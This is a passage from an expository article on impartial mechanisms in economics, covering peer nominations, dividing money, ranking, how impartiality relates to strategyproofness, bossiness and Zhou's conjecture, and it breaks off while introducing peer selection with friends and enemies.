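# Impartial mechanisms: rules under which no one's report affects their own outcome

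## What makes a mechanism impartial

In mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for collective decisions, a mechanism is impartial if nothing a participant reports can change what that participant receives. The idea applies where people judge one another and also stand to gain from the judgment, as when business partners divide a profit according to their views of each other's work, or colleagues pick a prize winner from among themselves. Economists and computer scientists have studied such mechanisms under this name since 2008, and much of their work is about what a group must give up to have one.

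### A prize and a tie

Suppose a group must give a prize to one of its members. Each member nominates one other member, and whoever has the most nominations wins, with ties broken by a fixed order such as alphabetical order. This is plurality rule, probably the first method most groups would think of. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) show in two lines that it is not impartial.

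Suppose a prize goes to whoever gets the most nominations in a group of three. Ana nominates Ben, Ben nominates Cleo, and Cleo nominates Ana. Everyone has one nomination, and Ana wins on the tie-break. If Ana nominates Cleo instead, Cleo wins with two nominations, while Ana still has one. Ana's ballot doesn't change her own count, but it determines whether she gets the prize.

The example also shows why Ana might misreport her opinion. If she thinks Cleo deserves the prize and reports that, Cleo wins. If she instead nominates Ben, whom she thinks less deserving, she creates a three-way tie and wins the prize herself. The problem doesn't depend much on alphabetical tie-breaking or on there being three people. In any group of three or more, if the nominations run in a circle so that everyone receives exactly one, the member favoured by the tie-break can make someone else the sole leader by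 changing her own nomination.

Tossing a coin to break ties does not make a nomination vote impartial. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey by Olckers and Walsh (2022), describes two contenders who tie with two nominations each and so have an even chance of winning. One of them can win for certain by withholding his nomination from the other.

*Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022) opens with an example from football. Robert Lewandowski won the 2021 FIFA men's player award with 48 votes, and Lionel Messi came second with 44. Both could vote as captains of their national teams. Lewandowski voted for Messi, but Messi did not vote for Lewandowski. Messi may simply have preferred other players, but under this kind of rule the ballots don't show whether a vote was sincere or calculated.

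### The formal definition

Each participant, or *agent*, gives the mechanism a *report*, such as a nomination, a ranking, or a view of how the others should share some money. A *profile* is the list of all agents' reports. An agent's *own outcome* is the part of the result that concerns her: whether she wins, how much she gets, or where she ranks.

A mechanism $f$ turns a profile of reports into a result. For any agent $i$, the profile consists of her own report $m_i$ and everyone else's reports $m_{-i}$. The mechanism is impartial if, for every agent $i$ and every possible $m_{-i}$, agent $i$'s own outcome is the same whatever she reports.

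For a prize, $f(m)$ is the name of the winner, and Holzman and Moulin's condition is

$$f(m_i, m_{-i}) = i \iff f(m_i', m_{-i}) = i$$

for every agent $i$, any two reports $m_i$ and $m_i'$ of hers, and all reports of the others. The condition covers only whether $i$ wins. If she loses, her report may still decide who wins. A crude example is a rule under which Ana alone chooses between Ben and Cleo. Ana can never win, and Ben and Cleo have no say, so no one's report touches her or his own outcome. The rule is impartial, though few groups would want it.

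For the division of a sum of money, let $f_i(m)$ be the share of agent $i$. De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, call a division rule impartial if

$$f_i(m_i, m_{-i}) = f_i(m_i', m_{-i}).$$

An impartial rule is easy to build. Suppose three partners have 300 dollars to divide, and each splits 100 dollars between the other two. Each partner's money then comes entirely from the other two, so her own split cannot affect it. But no one can get more than 200 dollars, even if all three partners agree that one of them earned 250. De Clippel and colleagues wanted impartial rules that carry out such an agreed division and always pay out the whole sum, and they found some for groups of four or more.

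In a ranking, an agent's outcome is her position. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, require that the position of agent $i$ in the final ranking not depend on the ranking she submits. If the other reports put her third, she stays third, though her report may decide who comes first. They also mention a stricter notion in the literature, under which an agent cannot affect whether she ranks above or below any particular other agent. The definition based on positions allows her report to swap the agents in first and fifth place while she stays third, but the stricter one does not.

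When a mechanism chooses the winner by lottery, $f_i(m)$ is the probability that agent $i$ wins, and the condition is the same equation as for shares. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) still use this definition in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*. It is weaker than requiring impartiality in every single draw. For example, a rule might toss a coin. On heads Ana wins if she nominated Ben, on tails she wins if she nominated Cleo, and otherwise Ben wins. Her chance is one half whomever she nominates, so the rule is impartial under this definition. But if she saw the coin before she voted, she could make sure she won. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2011) discuss this difference, adopt the weaker condition as their definition, and observe that their own lotteries also meet the stronger one.

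None of these conditions requires the result to be good. For example, a rule that gives Ben the prize every year, whatever anyone reports, is impartial. Impartiality is hard to achieve only when a group also wants the reports to affect the result.

### Interest and opinion

The definition is useful only if a decision can be split into the part an agent has a stake in and the part on which she only has a view. In his lecture slides *Impartial decision making among peers*, Moulin (2010) treats this separation as necessary for any impartial process and lists four cases in which he finds it plausible.

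| Decision | The agent's interest | Her opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a dollar | Her own share | How to divide the remainder among the others |
| Awarding a prize | Whether she wins | Who should win if she does not |
| Ranking peers | Her own rank | How to rank the others |
| A biased jury | Whether one of her own candidates wins | Who should win among her own candidates, and who among the rest |

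The jury is an unusual case because the jurors are not competing for anything themselves. Each juror is attached to some of the candidates, who might be her students or compatriots. Her report must not affect whether one of them wins. An impartial rule could still let her influence which of them wins if one does, and which other candidate wins if none does.

An *opinion* here is an agent's disinterested view of what the others deserve. Holzman and Moulin assume that each agent has such a view alongside her selfish preferences, which concern only whether she herself gets the prize. They admit that this restriction on selfish preferences is extreme. Under it, an agent can only want to win, want not to win (some prizes are chores), or not care. An impartial rule works the same way in all three cases, so whoever runs it need not find out which one applies.

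If agents care only about their own outcomes, impartiality implies *strategyproofness*, which means that truthful reporting is always at least as good for an agent as any other report. This assumption is false of an agent who would like her friend to win. Impartiality itself is defined by the equations above without reference to preferences, so anyone can check it by looking at the rule.

### Why a ban on self-evaluation is not enough

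Many organisations try to keep peer judgments honest by forbidding people to judge themselves. De Clippel and colleagues count this ban as one of two separate requirements. It prevents what they call overt partiality, where an agent claims a large share for herself, but not the covert kind, where she skews her report on the others to raise her own share indirectly.

Plurality rule without self-nomination is not impartial. Ana cannot add to her own count, but her vote can change the other candidates' counts, and the prize depends on how her count compares with theirs. The same problem arises in any method that scores people on other people's ratings and then compares the scores. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study in which AI language models rate one another, excludes each model's rating of itself but notes that the protocol is still not impartial, since a model's ratings of its competitors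 can affect its own rank.

Impartiality also doesn't require a ban on self-evaluation. In *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, by Cembrano and colleagues, each agent ranks the whole group, including herself. One of the paper's mechanisms uses only whether each agent placed a certain other agent above or below herself. It is still impartial, because that comparison affects only other people's positions.

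Leaving out self-ratings can also reverse a ranking that everyone agrees on, as Ng and Sun (2003) show in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*. Suppose A gives himself 90 and B 80, while B, a harsher marker, gives A 60 and herself 50. Both rate A higher. Without the self-ratings, however, A gets 60 and B gets 80, because each is scored only by the other and A marks more generously.

### An old problem

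Groups chose among their own members by counting votes long before anyone defined impartiality. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) cites ostracism, by which the citizens of Athens in the fifth century BC could exile one of their number for ten years. Each voter scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery, and the man named on the most pieces had to leave. The ancient texts collected in translation by California State University, Northridge agree on a threshold of 6,000, but Philochorus applies it to the votes against one man and Plutarch to the total number of votes.

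Ostracism followed plurality rule, except that the "winner" was exiled. A citizen who feared exile had a reason to write the name of whoever else was likely to draw many votes, even if he thought a third man more dangerous to the city. With thousands of sherds cast, a man's own vote would seldom have decided his fate, so the temptation was probably weak for any single voter. It was stronger for men who had followers. Plutarch, in *Alcibiades* (1916 translation), relates that when the vote was about to fall on Phaeax, Alcibiades or Nicias, Alcibiades and Nicias joined their parties and turned the vote against Hyperbolus. He adds that, in some accounts, Alcibiades's partner was Phaeax. Plutarch was writing some five centuries after the event, so the details may be unreliable.

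The story also shows a limit of the definition, which restricts only how an agent's report affects that agent's own outcome. Under an impartial rule, Alcibiades could not have improved his position with his own sherd, but Nicias's followers could still have used theirs to save Nicias.

### Where the concept comes from

Holzman and Moulin trace the concept of impartial decision making to the 2008 work of de Clippel and colleagues, who had in mind partners dividing a surplus at the end of the year. A few years earlier, Kato and Ohseto had built mechanisms of the same mathematical form for exchange economies. Their rules give all the goods to one agent, and no agent can affect whether she is the one who receives them. But the messages in these rules are abstract signals that express no opinion about who deserves anything. Impartiality in this sense is different from the impartial observer of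 the economist John Harsanyi, an imaginary judge who compares societies without knowing whose place in them she will occupy.

Two groups then extended impartiality from money to prizes at about the same time. Holzman and Moulin, whose paper circulated as a manuscript in 2010 and appeared in 2013, let each agent nominate one other agent and asked which desirable properties an impartial rule can have. Their definition is still used, for instance in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), which applies it to peer review where the reviewers also have papers under consideration. Alon and colleagues let each agent approve any number of others and asked how close an impartial rule that selects a fixed number of winners can come to picking the agents with the most approvals.

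Alon and colleagues assumed that an agent gets a utility of one if the mechanism selects her and zero if it does not, and they required that her own votes not affect her chance of selection. They called this condition strategyproofness and noted that Holzman and Moulin call it impartiality.

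## Why impartiality implies strategyproofness, and when the reverse holds

A strategy is *dominant* for an agent if it serves her at least as well as any other, whatever the other agents do. So strategyproofness, as defined in the previous section, means that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes such a strategy as "always a best response, regardless of the other players' behavior". Under a strategyproof mechanism, an agent does not need to guess what the others will report.

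### Why every report is dominant

The proof assumes that agent $i$ cares only about her own outcome, so her utility has the form $u_i(f_i(m))$. Olckers and Walsh note that most models of peer evaluation assume this.

Let $m_i^*$ be the report that truthfully expresses agent $i$'s opinion, and let $m_i$ be any other report. The proof takes three steps.

1. Fix the others' reports $m_{-i}$. By impartiality, $f_i(m_i^*, m_{-i}) = f_i(m_i, m_{-i})$.
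2. Since her utility depends only on her own outcome, $u_i(f_i(m_i^*, m_{-i})) = u_i(f_i(m_i, m_{-i}))$. The truthful report is therefore at least as good as $m_i$.
3. Nothing in the first two steps depended on which $m_{-i}$ we fixed, so the truthful report is at least as good whatever the others do. It is a dominant strategy.

The proof does not use the fact that $m_i^*$ is truthful. Any report could take its place, so under an impartial rule every report is dominant. Holzman and Moulin conclude that they can set incentives aside and judge a rule only by how it combines the agents' opinions. However, an impartial rule gives agents no selfish reason to tell the truth, just as it gives them none to lie.

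Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, call strategyproofness and impartiality equivalent when an agent's utility depends only on her chance of selection. They concede that this assumption seems restrictive, but add that the results of Alon and colleagues also hold if agents care who else wins, as long as each puts her own selection first.

### The reverse, when everyone wants more

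The proof above does not show that impartiality and strategyproofness are equivalent, because equivalence also requires every strategyproof rule to be impartial. This converse holds for prizes and for money under two conditions. Each agent must be known to want more of the outcome (a larger share, say, or a higher chance of winning), and every report the rule allows must be the truthful one for some opinion she could hold.

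Suppose a rule is not impartial. Then for some agent $i$ and some reports $m_{-i}$ of the others, there are two reports $a$ and $b$ with

$$f_i(a, m_{-i}) < f_i(b, m_{-i}).$$

By the second condition, agent $i$ could hold an opinion for which $a$ is the truthful report. If she does, and the others report $m_{-i}$, she gets more by reporting $b$, so truthful reporting is not dominant and the rule is not strategyproof. Therefore, under these two conditions, a strategyproof rule must be impartial.

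In the three-way tie of the previous section, $a$ is Ana's nomination of Cleo and $b$ is her nomination of Ben.

Niemeyer and Preusser (2023), in *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, give the same argument for lotteries. Let $u_i > 0$ be the agent's payoff from winning, with losing worth zero, and let $\varphi_i$ be her probability of winning. If $a$ is the truthful report, strategyproofness requires

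$$u_i\,\varphi_i(a, m_{-i}) \ge u_i\,\varphi_i(b, m_{-i}).$$

If $b$ is the truthful report, the inequality must also hold with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Dividing both inequalities by $u_i$ shows that each probability is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. The size of the payoff doesn't matter and may even vary with what the agents know. If $u_i$ is always negative, as for a chore, dividing by it reverses both inequalities, and the probabilities are still equal.

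The sign must be fixed in advance, though. Suppose a department offers the job of chair to Ana and gives it to Ben if she declines. The department doesn't know whether Ana wants the job. Answering truthfully is dominant for her, so the rule is strategyproof, but it is not impartial because her answer decides whether she gets the job.

The second condition can also fail, in a rather trivial way. Suppose the three partners each split 100 dollars between the other two, but anyone who hands in a blank form loses her own share. If every partner has some opinion about the other two, a blank form is never truthful and never profitable, so the rule remains strategyproof. But it is no longer impartial, since a partner can change her own share by leaving the form blank.

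### A second-price auction

The best-known strategyproof mechanism that is not impartial is probably the second-price auction. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the object but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is for sale and the highest bid other than Ana's is 80 dollars. The table shows her gain (the painting's value to her minus what she pays) for two possible values.

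| Ana's bid | What happens to her | Gain if the painting is worth $100 to her | Gain if it is worth $60 to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $80 | She gets the painting and pays $80 | $20 | −$20 |
| Below $80 | She gets nothing and pays nothing | $0 | $0 |

Ana's bid decides which row she ends up in, so the auction is not impartial, but a truthful bid always puts her in the better row. If the painting is worth 100 dollars to her and she bids 100, she wins and gains 20 dollars, and no other bid gets her more. If it is worth 60 and she bids 60, she loses the auction, which is better for her than paying 80 to win.

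The same holds for other numbers. Let $v$ be the painting's value to Ana and $p$ the highest bid among the others. Her bid doesn't affect $p$. It only determines whether she buys the painting at that price, and buying it is worth $v - p$ to her. A bid of $v$ wins when $v - p$ is positive and loses when it is negative, which is what she would choose if she knew $p$.

The proof of the converse fails here because bidders with different values can rank the same outcomes differently. If Ana values the painting at 100 dollars, she prefers buying it for 80 to getting nothing, but if she values it at 60, she prefers nothing. The auction can therefore let her report affect her outcome without giving her a reason to misstate it. With a prize that everyone wants, everyone prefers winning to losing, so if some report won Ana the prize, she would send it whatever her opinion.

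### Menus

Economists have a way of describing mechanisms that covers both the auction and the impartial rule. Once the other agents have reported, only certain outcomes remain open to agent $i$. The set of these is her *menu*:

$$M_i(m_{-i}) = \{\, f_i(m_i, m_{-i}) : m_i \text{ is a possible report} \,\}.$$

Ana's menu in the auction has two options. She can buy the painting for 80 dollars, or get nothing and pay nothing. The other bidders' bids determine the menu, and she selects an option from it with her own bid.

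Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, build on a theorem they credit to the economist Peter Hammond (1979). A mechanism in which agents report their preferences is strategyproof if and only if each agent always gets her favourite item from her menu, according to her reported preferences. If an agent gets her favourite item when she reports truthfully, she can't do better with another report, because it would still get her an item from the same menu. Conversely, every item on the menu can be obtained with some report, so if a truthful agent received less than her favourite, she could switch to a report that obtains it, and the mechanism would not be strategyproof.

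Under an impartial rule, the agent's menu has exactly one item, so the agent always gets the best item on it.

Menus also give a shorter proof of the converse. If every agent prefers more to less and the rule is strategyproof, a truthful agent always gets the largest item on her menu, whatever her opinion. Every possible report is truthful for some opinion, so every report gets her that same item. Her menu therefore contains nothing else, and the rule is impartial.

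In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) call an agent's influence over her own outcome her freedom and measure it by her menu. An impartial rule gives no one any freedom in this sense. They prove that one strategyproof mechanism is at least as good as another for every agent in every case, and sometimes better, if and only if each agent's menu always includes everything on her menu under the other mechanism, and sometimes includes more. The proof assumes that any outcome could be an agent's favourite.

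This result shows one thing a group gives up by requiring impartiality when some members may not want the prize. Suppose we change an impartial rule for a prize so that the winner can decline, leaving the prize unawarded. The winner's menu grows from one item to two, so the new rule is not impartial. But it is still strategyproof, it helps a winner who didn't want the prize, and no other agent's own outcome gets worse. Holzman and Moulin are aware that under their rules Jack may win a prize he doesn't want while Jill would have liked it. They treat this as irrelevant by design, since they want the result to depend on opinions and not on who wants to win.

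Gonczarowski and colleagues use menus mainly to explain mechanisms to participants. Their descriptions first calculate a participant's menu from the others' reports, then give her the item on it that she ranked highest. She can see that her report doesn't affect the menu and that reporting truthfully gets her the best item on it. An impartial rule doesn't need the second step. A rule is impartial if an organiser can work out Ana's outcome without opening Ana's ballot, and can do the same for everyone else. This is easy in the division of 300 dollars, because each partner's share is the sum of what the other two give her. It is sometimes impossible with plurality voting, because the organiser may need Ana's ballot to know how many votes Ben and Cleo have.

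### Why an impartial rule has to be bossy

Under an impartial mechanism, an agent's report can affect only other agents' outcomes. Economists call a mechanism *bossy* if some agent can change another agent's outcome without changing her own. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness, the condition that rules this out, in 1981.

Basteck and Lojkine give an example of a mechanism that is not bossy. Three agents take turns to choose from three objects, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first agent affects the other two only by taking an object that one of them could have had. If her report changes but she still takes the same object, nothing changes for them. The rule under which Ana alone chooses a winner between Ben and Cleo is bossy, because Ana gets nothing either way but her report decides the outcome for the other two.

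An impartial rule that is not bossy must be constant, meaning that it gives the same result whatever anyone reports. To prove it, take any two profiles, $m$ and $m'$, and change the reports from the first to the second one agent at a time:

$$(m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n) \to (m_1', m_2, \dots, m_n) \to (m_1', m_2', \dots, m_n) \to \cdots \to (m_1', m_2', \dots, m_n').$$

At each step, only one agent changes her report. By impartiality, her outcome stays the same. Since the rule is non-bossy, everyone else's outcome then stays the same. After $n$ steps, the reports have changed from $m$ to $m'$, so the rule gives the same result at both.

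A lemma by Basteck and Lojkine leads to the same conclusion. If an agent is not bossy, she can bring about at most as many different combinations of outcomes for the others as there are items on her own menu. Under an impartial rule her menu has only one item, so an agent who is not bossy cannot affect the others' outcomes. They take the lemma to mean that a bossy agent has more power over others than freedom to choose her own outcome. Under an impartial rule she has no such freedom, so any power over others exceeds it.

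The result implies that some two-person problems have only constant impartial rules, which ignore both people's reports. If a prize must go to Ana or Ben, neither can change the other's outcome without changing their own, so no rule is bossy and every impartial rule is constant. The same is true when two partners must divide a fixed sum, since whatever one doesn't get goes to the other.

Mechanism designers usually try to avoid bossiness, partly to prevent collusion. A bossy agent can do someone else a favour without changing her own outcome. Basteck and Lojkine report that when a mechanism assigns one object to each agent, a strategyproof rule is safe from manipulation by groups if and only if it is not bossy.

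Holzman and Moulin take the opposite view and call bossiness "a desirable feature in our context". In peer evaluation people report on others, and a nomination is supposed to help the person nominated. In an auction, where people report on themselves, there is no obvious reason why Ana's taste in paintings should decide whether Ben or Cleo gets something that Ana doesn't. Holzman and Moulin even look for rules under which every agent can, in some situation, affect whether any given other agent wins. Collusion is still a risk under such rules, but the constancy result means that a group can't remove that risk by banning bossiness unless it ignores everyone's reports.

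### Zhou's conjecture

Impartial rules also turned up in the study of pure exchange economies, a problem unrelated to peer evaluation. In such an economy, a group has fixed amounts of several goods to divide, and each agent has preferences over bundles of them. A mechanism determines the division from the preferences agents report. Ideally, it would be strategyproof and also efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

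In 1991, the economist Lin Zhou proved that with two agents, only dictatorial mechanisms are both strategyproof and efficient. In a dictatorial mechanism, the same agent gets everything no matter what anyone reports. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein had already found an exception with three agents. In their mechanism, the third agent's preferences determine whether the first or the second gets all the goods, and the third gets nothing. Zhou conjectured that with three or more agents, every strategyproof and efficient mechanism has at least one agent who always gets nothing.

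Kato and Ohseto (2002), in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies*, found counterexamples for four or more agents. They divide all possible preferences into two groups, A and B, in any way they like, for example by whether someone prefers an apple to a pear. All agents but one stand in a ring. Whatever she reports herself, an agent in the ring gets all the goods if her neighbour on a fixed side reports a preference from B and everyone else in the ring reports one from A. If no one in the ring qualifies, the agent outside it gets everything.

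With Ana, Ben and Cleo in the ring and Dan outside it, the rule works as follows.

| Who gets everything | Ana reports | Ben reports | Cleo reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A or B | A | B |
| Ben | B | A or B | A |
| Cleo | A | B | A or B |
| Dan | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

There are eight combinations of reports, and each of the four agents gets everything in two of them. Ana gets everything in her row whether she reports A or B, and the same holds for Ben and Cleo in theirs. Dan's report has no effect. The rule is therefore impartial, and by the proof at the start of this section it is strategyproof. It is also efficient, since every agent wants more of every good and any other division would take something from the agent who has everything. But no agent always gets nothing, so the conjecture is false for four agents.

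Holzman and Moulin turn any rule for choosing a prize winner into a mechanism for allocating goods. They assign a nomination to each possible preference, so that every nomination corresponds to some preference, and give all the goods to the winner. Everyone prefers all the goods to none, so the conditions for the converse hold, and this mechanism is strategyproof if and only if the prize rule is impartial. They also describe a variant of the ring in which the outsider's message counts too, by deciding which of two agents in the ring wins whenever the winner comes from the ring.

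The counterexamples need four agents because, as Kato and Ohseto prove, no rule of this kind works for three. Here is their short argument in terms of impartiality. Suppose an impartial rule always gives everything to one of three agents, and each of them can win. Let agent 1 win at the profile $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, agent 2 at $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ and agent 3 at $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$. Consider the mixed profile $(z_1, x_2, y_3)$.

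- Agent 1 still wins if she alone changes her report and the profile becomes $(z_1, x_2, x_3)$. So agent 3 loses there, and by impartiality she also loses at $(z_1, x_2, y_3)$, where only her own report is different.
- Agent 2 still wins at $(y_1, x_2, y_3)$. So agent 1 loses there, and also at $(z_1, x_2, y_3)$.
- Agent 3 still wins at $(z_1, z_2, y_3)$. So agent 2 loses there, and also at $(z_1, x_2, y_3)$.

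No one wins at the mixed profile, which contradicts the assumption that the rule always has a winner, so at least one of the three agents can never win. Holzman and Moulin sharpen this result by showing that, with three agents, an impartial rule for a prize is either constant or lets one agent choose between the other two.

This did not settle Zhou's conjecture for three agents, because a mechanism in an exchange economy may also split the goods. Momi (2013) proved that case in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*. Any strategyproof and efficient mechanism for three agents that isn't dictatorial depends only on the preferences of one agent, who always gets nothing. Momi also proved that a strategyproof and efficient mechanism that isn't bossy must be dictatorial, for any number of agents. This theorem resembles the constancy result above, since a dictatorial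 mechanism in this sense is constant. It is much harder to prove because it doesn't assume impartiality.

### Obvious strategyproofness

People can use a strategyproof mechanism without noticing that it is strategyproof. In second-price auctions, for instance, laboratory subjects often fail to bid their true values. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter condition, meant to capture when a dominant strategy is easy to recognise. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where an agent might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if truthful reporting is obviously dominant for everyone.

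The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Li compares a truthful bid of 10 dollars with a bid of 11. The higher bid might win the object for much less than 10, while the truthful bid might lose, so the best outcome from lying beats the worst outcome from telling the truth. To see that overbidding doesn't help, a bidder has to compare the two bids case by case, holding the other bids fixed. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, passes the test. While the price is below 10 dollars, quitting gets the bidder nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at 10 can't do worse.

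Li's experiment compared three pairs of mechanisms. In theory, both mechanisms in each pair should lead to the same results, but only one was obviously strategyproof. Subjects played their dominant strategies significantly more often in that one, and the difference remained after five rounds with feedback.

One might expect impartial rules to pass easily, given that an agent's report doesn't affect her own outcome at all. In fact they generally fail when everyone reports at the same time. Each agent then has only one decision to make, and she makes it without knowing anything about the other reports. For the truthful report $m_i^*$ and any other report $m_i$, Li's condition becomes

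$$\max_{m_{-i}} u_i(f_i(m_i, m_{-i})) \;\le\; \min_{m_{-i}} u_i(f_i(m_i^*, m_{-i})).$$

Under an impartial rule, $f_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own report, so we can write it as $g_i(m_{-i})$ on both sides:

$$\max_{m_{-i}} u_i(g_i(m_{-i})) \;\le\; \min_{m_{-i}} u_i(g_i(m_{-i})).$$

A quantity's highest value exceeds its lowest unless the quantity never changes, so the condition holds only if agent $i$ is equally well off whatever the others report. If a rule is not constant, at least one agent's outcome varies with the others' reports. If she has a choice of reports and prefers some of these outcomes to others, the rule is not obviously strategyproof.

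The exception is a rule that asks for reports only from people whose own outcomes are fixed. Niemeyer and Preusser study jury mechanisms, in which some agents are jurors, who decide the winner but can never win, and the rest are candidates, whose reports have no effect. The rule under which Ana chooses between Ben and Cleo is a jury mechanism with Ana as the only juror. If the organiser asks only the jurors, each juror knows that she will lose, so her best and worst cases are the same, and the candidates have no decisions to make.

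Asking people in turn solves the problem for the auction but doesn't help much here. When the first agent with a real choice makes it, all combinations of the others' reports are still possible, so the inequality above applies to her unchanged and her outcome must already be fixed. So no order of asking works if everyone whose report matters can both win and lose, as in the ring with Ana, Ben and Cleo.

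An agent may not see that her report has no effect on her own outcome. Ana may win or lose whichever colleague she names, and the same is true under plurality voting in a large enough group. If she considers only what could happen after each ballot, without holding the other ballots fixed, she can't tell an impartial rule from one that rewards tactical voting. Unlike a bidder who misunderstands a second-price auction and can lose money, an agent who misunderstands an impartial rule can't harm herself, because every report is dominant. But she may distort the result by rating a strong rival low, which gains her nothing and which the rule will count as her opinion.

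Li also proves that the rules with an obviously strategyproof version are exactly those that an organiser can carry out when she deals with each agent privately and can only make promises that the agent could catch her breaking. Most impartial rules therefore require trust beyond such promises. If ballots are secret, Ana has to take the organiser's word that her own ballot played no part in whether she won. If the ballots and the rule were published, she could check by working out her outcome from the other ballots alone.

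## What impartiality does not secure: honesty, effort and resistance to favours

Since every report is dominant under an impartial rule, a selfish agent is indifferent between an honest ballot and a random one.

Suppose five people use a rule that Holzman and Moulin call majority with default. Eva is the default agent, and the rule ignores her ballot. Ana, Ben, Cleo or Dan wins with three votes from among those four, and otherwise Eva wins. Nobody may nominate herself, so each of the four needs the votes of the other three. The rule is impartial because Ana's ballot can't add to her own votes, and she needs three votes however many the others get.

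An *equilibrium* is a profile in which no agent can improve her own outcome by changing her report alone. Each of the five can nominate any of four others, so there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ profiles, all of which are equilibria if the agents are selfish. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all believe that Dan deserves the prize. If they nominate him, he wins. If each nominates whoever comes to mind first, Eva will probably win, even if nobody thinks she deserves it. Olckers and Walsh warn that an impartial rule can give the prize to someone who would get no nominations if everyone were truthful, and that nobody then has an incentive to correct the result.

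Impartiality also gives people no selfish reason to make an effort. Suppose Ana would need an afternoon to read her colleagues' work before she could judge it. She would rather spend the afternoon on something else, and the reading can't change what she gets, so if she is selfish she skips it. Other rules can have a similar problem. Under plurality rule, a selfish voter would spend the afternoon finding out how the others mean to vote, which is no better for the quality of the decision. Under an impartial rule, careful judgement needs another source, such as payments for accurate reports or a sense of duty.

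### A slight preference for honesty

The usual reply is that most people would rather be honest when nothing is at stake for them. If Ana has even a tiny preference for honesty, it breaks the tie between her possible reports and makes the truthful one strictly best for her.

Olckers and Walsh attribute an assumption like this to *The Scholarship Assignment Problem* (Amorós, Corchón and Moreno, 2002), but that paper assumes something slightly different, a preference for a correct result rather than for honesty as such. In the paper, a group of professors must rank students for scholarships of different prestige. Each professor has one student of his own, and all the professors know the true ranking. They are "moderately selfish", which means that each cares first about his own student's position and, with that position fixed, prefers the others to stand in their true order.

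In one of the paper's mechanisms, for four or more students, one professor submits an order of all the students except his own, and three other professors determine where his student goes. Since he can't affect his own student's place, any concern he has for the true order, however weak, makes reporting that order his strictly dominant strategy.

This works because nobody else has a say in how the other students rank. When several people's votes decide the result, a preference for good results can lead to lying. Suppose Ana thinks Dan is the most deserving, Cleo the next and Eva the least, while Ben and Dan both nominate Cleo. If Ana nominates Dan, Cleo is one vote short and Eva wins. If Ana nominates Cleo, Cleo wins. Ana loses in both cases, so she will name Dan if she prefers honesty as such, but misreport by naming Cleo if she wants a deserving winner. Truth-telling is therefore not a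 dominant strategy for a public-spirited agent, even though the rule is impartial.

The reply is also limited because it assumes only a slight preference for honesty. That preference may lead Ana to report the opinion she already has, but it won't make her give up an afternoon to form a better one. It also determines her choice only if no other motive does.

### A friend and a bribe

Under an impartial rule, people often still have a reason to lie about who is most worthy, because they care who else wins. Suppose Ben and Cleo nominate Dan, and Ana also thinks Dan is the most worthy, but she is a friend of Eva's. If Ana nominates Dan, he has the three votes he needs and wins. If she nominates anyone else, Eva wins by default. Ana can't win either way, because two of the three people whose votes she would need have named Dan. Her nomination therefore doesn't affect her own outcome, as impartiality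 requires. But if she wants Eva to have the prize, she does better by naming Ben than by truthfully naming Dan.

A bribe can have the same effect as friendship. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 dollars to Eva, and she offers Ana 50 dollars not to nominate Dan. Under plurality rule, Ana might have to weigh the offer against her own chances, since her vote can affect whether she wins. Under an impartial rule it can't, so she profits from any bribe. If she dislikes lying, the bribe only has to be large enough to make up for that.

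Moulin defines impartiality more broadly in *Impartial Peer Evaluation*. A rule is impartial if an agent's message never influences the aspects of the decision that matter to her. Majority with default fails this definition because Eva's success matters to Ana. But people can care about anything, so a rule that satisfied the definition for every possible attachment would have to ignore all reports. Moulin accepts that no rule can remove partiality from peer evaluation entirely, and cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if people may have any preferences over three or more possible results, the only strategyproof rules without lotteries are dictatorships.

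Another approach is to require protection against groups. Alon and colleagues call a mechanism group strategyproof if no coalition can make every member better off by misreporting together. Many impartial lotteries fail this test. Suppose an organiser draws one ballot at random and gives the prize to the person named on it. No one's ballot affects her own chance, but two members who agree to name each other each raise their chance of winning by $1/n$.

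Group strategyproof mechanisms can guarantee little better than a random choice of winners. Alon and colleagues study mechanisms that pick $k$ winners from $n$ agents, and measure each one by its winners' total votes as a fraction of the total held by the $k$ most popular agents. They prove that no group strategyproof randomized mechanism can guarantee more than $k/(n-1)$ on average. Ignoring the votes and picking $k$ agents at random guarantees $k/n$. With ten agents and one winner, using the votes can therefore raise the guarantee from a tenth to at most a ninth.

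Even this condition doesn't rule out Eva's bribe. When there is one prize and no lottery, two people can't both gain from a joint lie, because only one of them can win. So any impartial rule of this kind meets the condition when side payments are impossible, but meeting it gives little assurance once Eva can share her gain with Ana.

### Counting only neutral votes

Amorós and colleagues mention agents with friends and enemies at the end of their paper but leave the case open. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) study a version with a single winner in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*. A planner wants to give a grant to one of $n$ agents, each of whom is either needy or not. The agents all know who is needy, but the planner doesn't. Any two agents are friends, enemies or neutral, and the relationship is always mutual.

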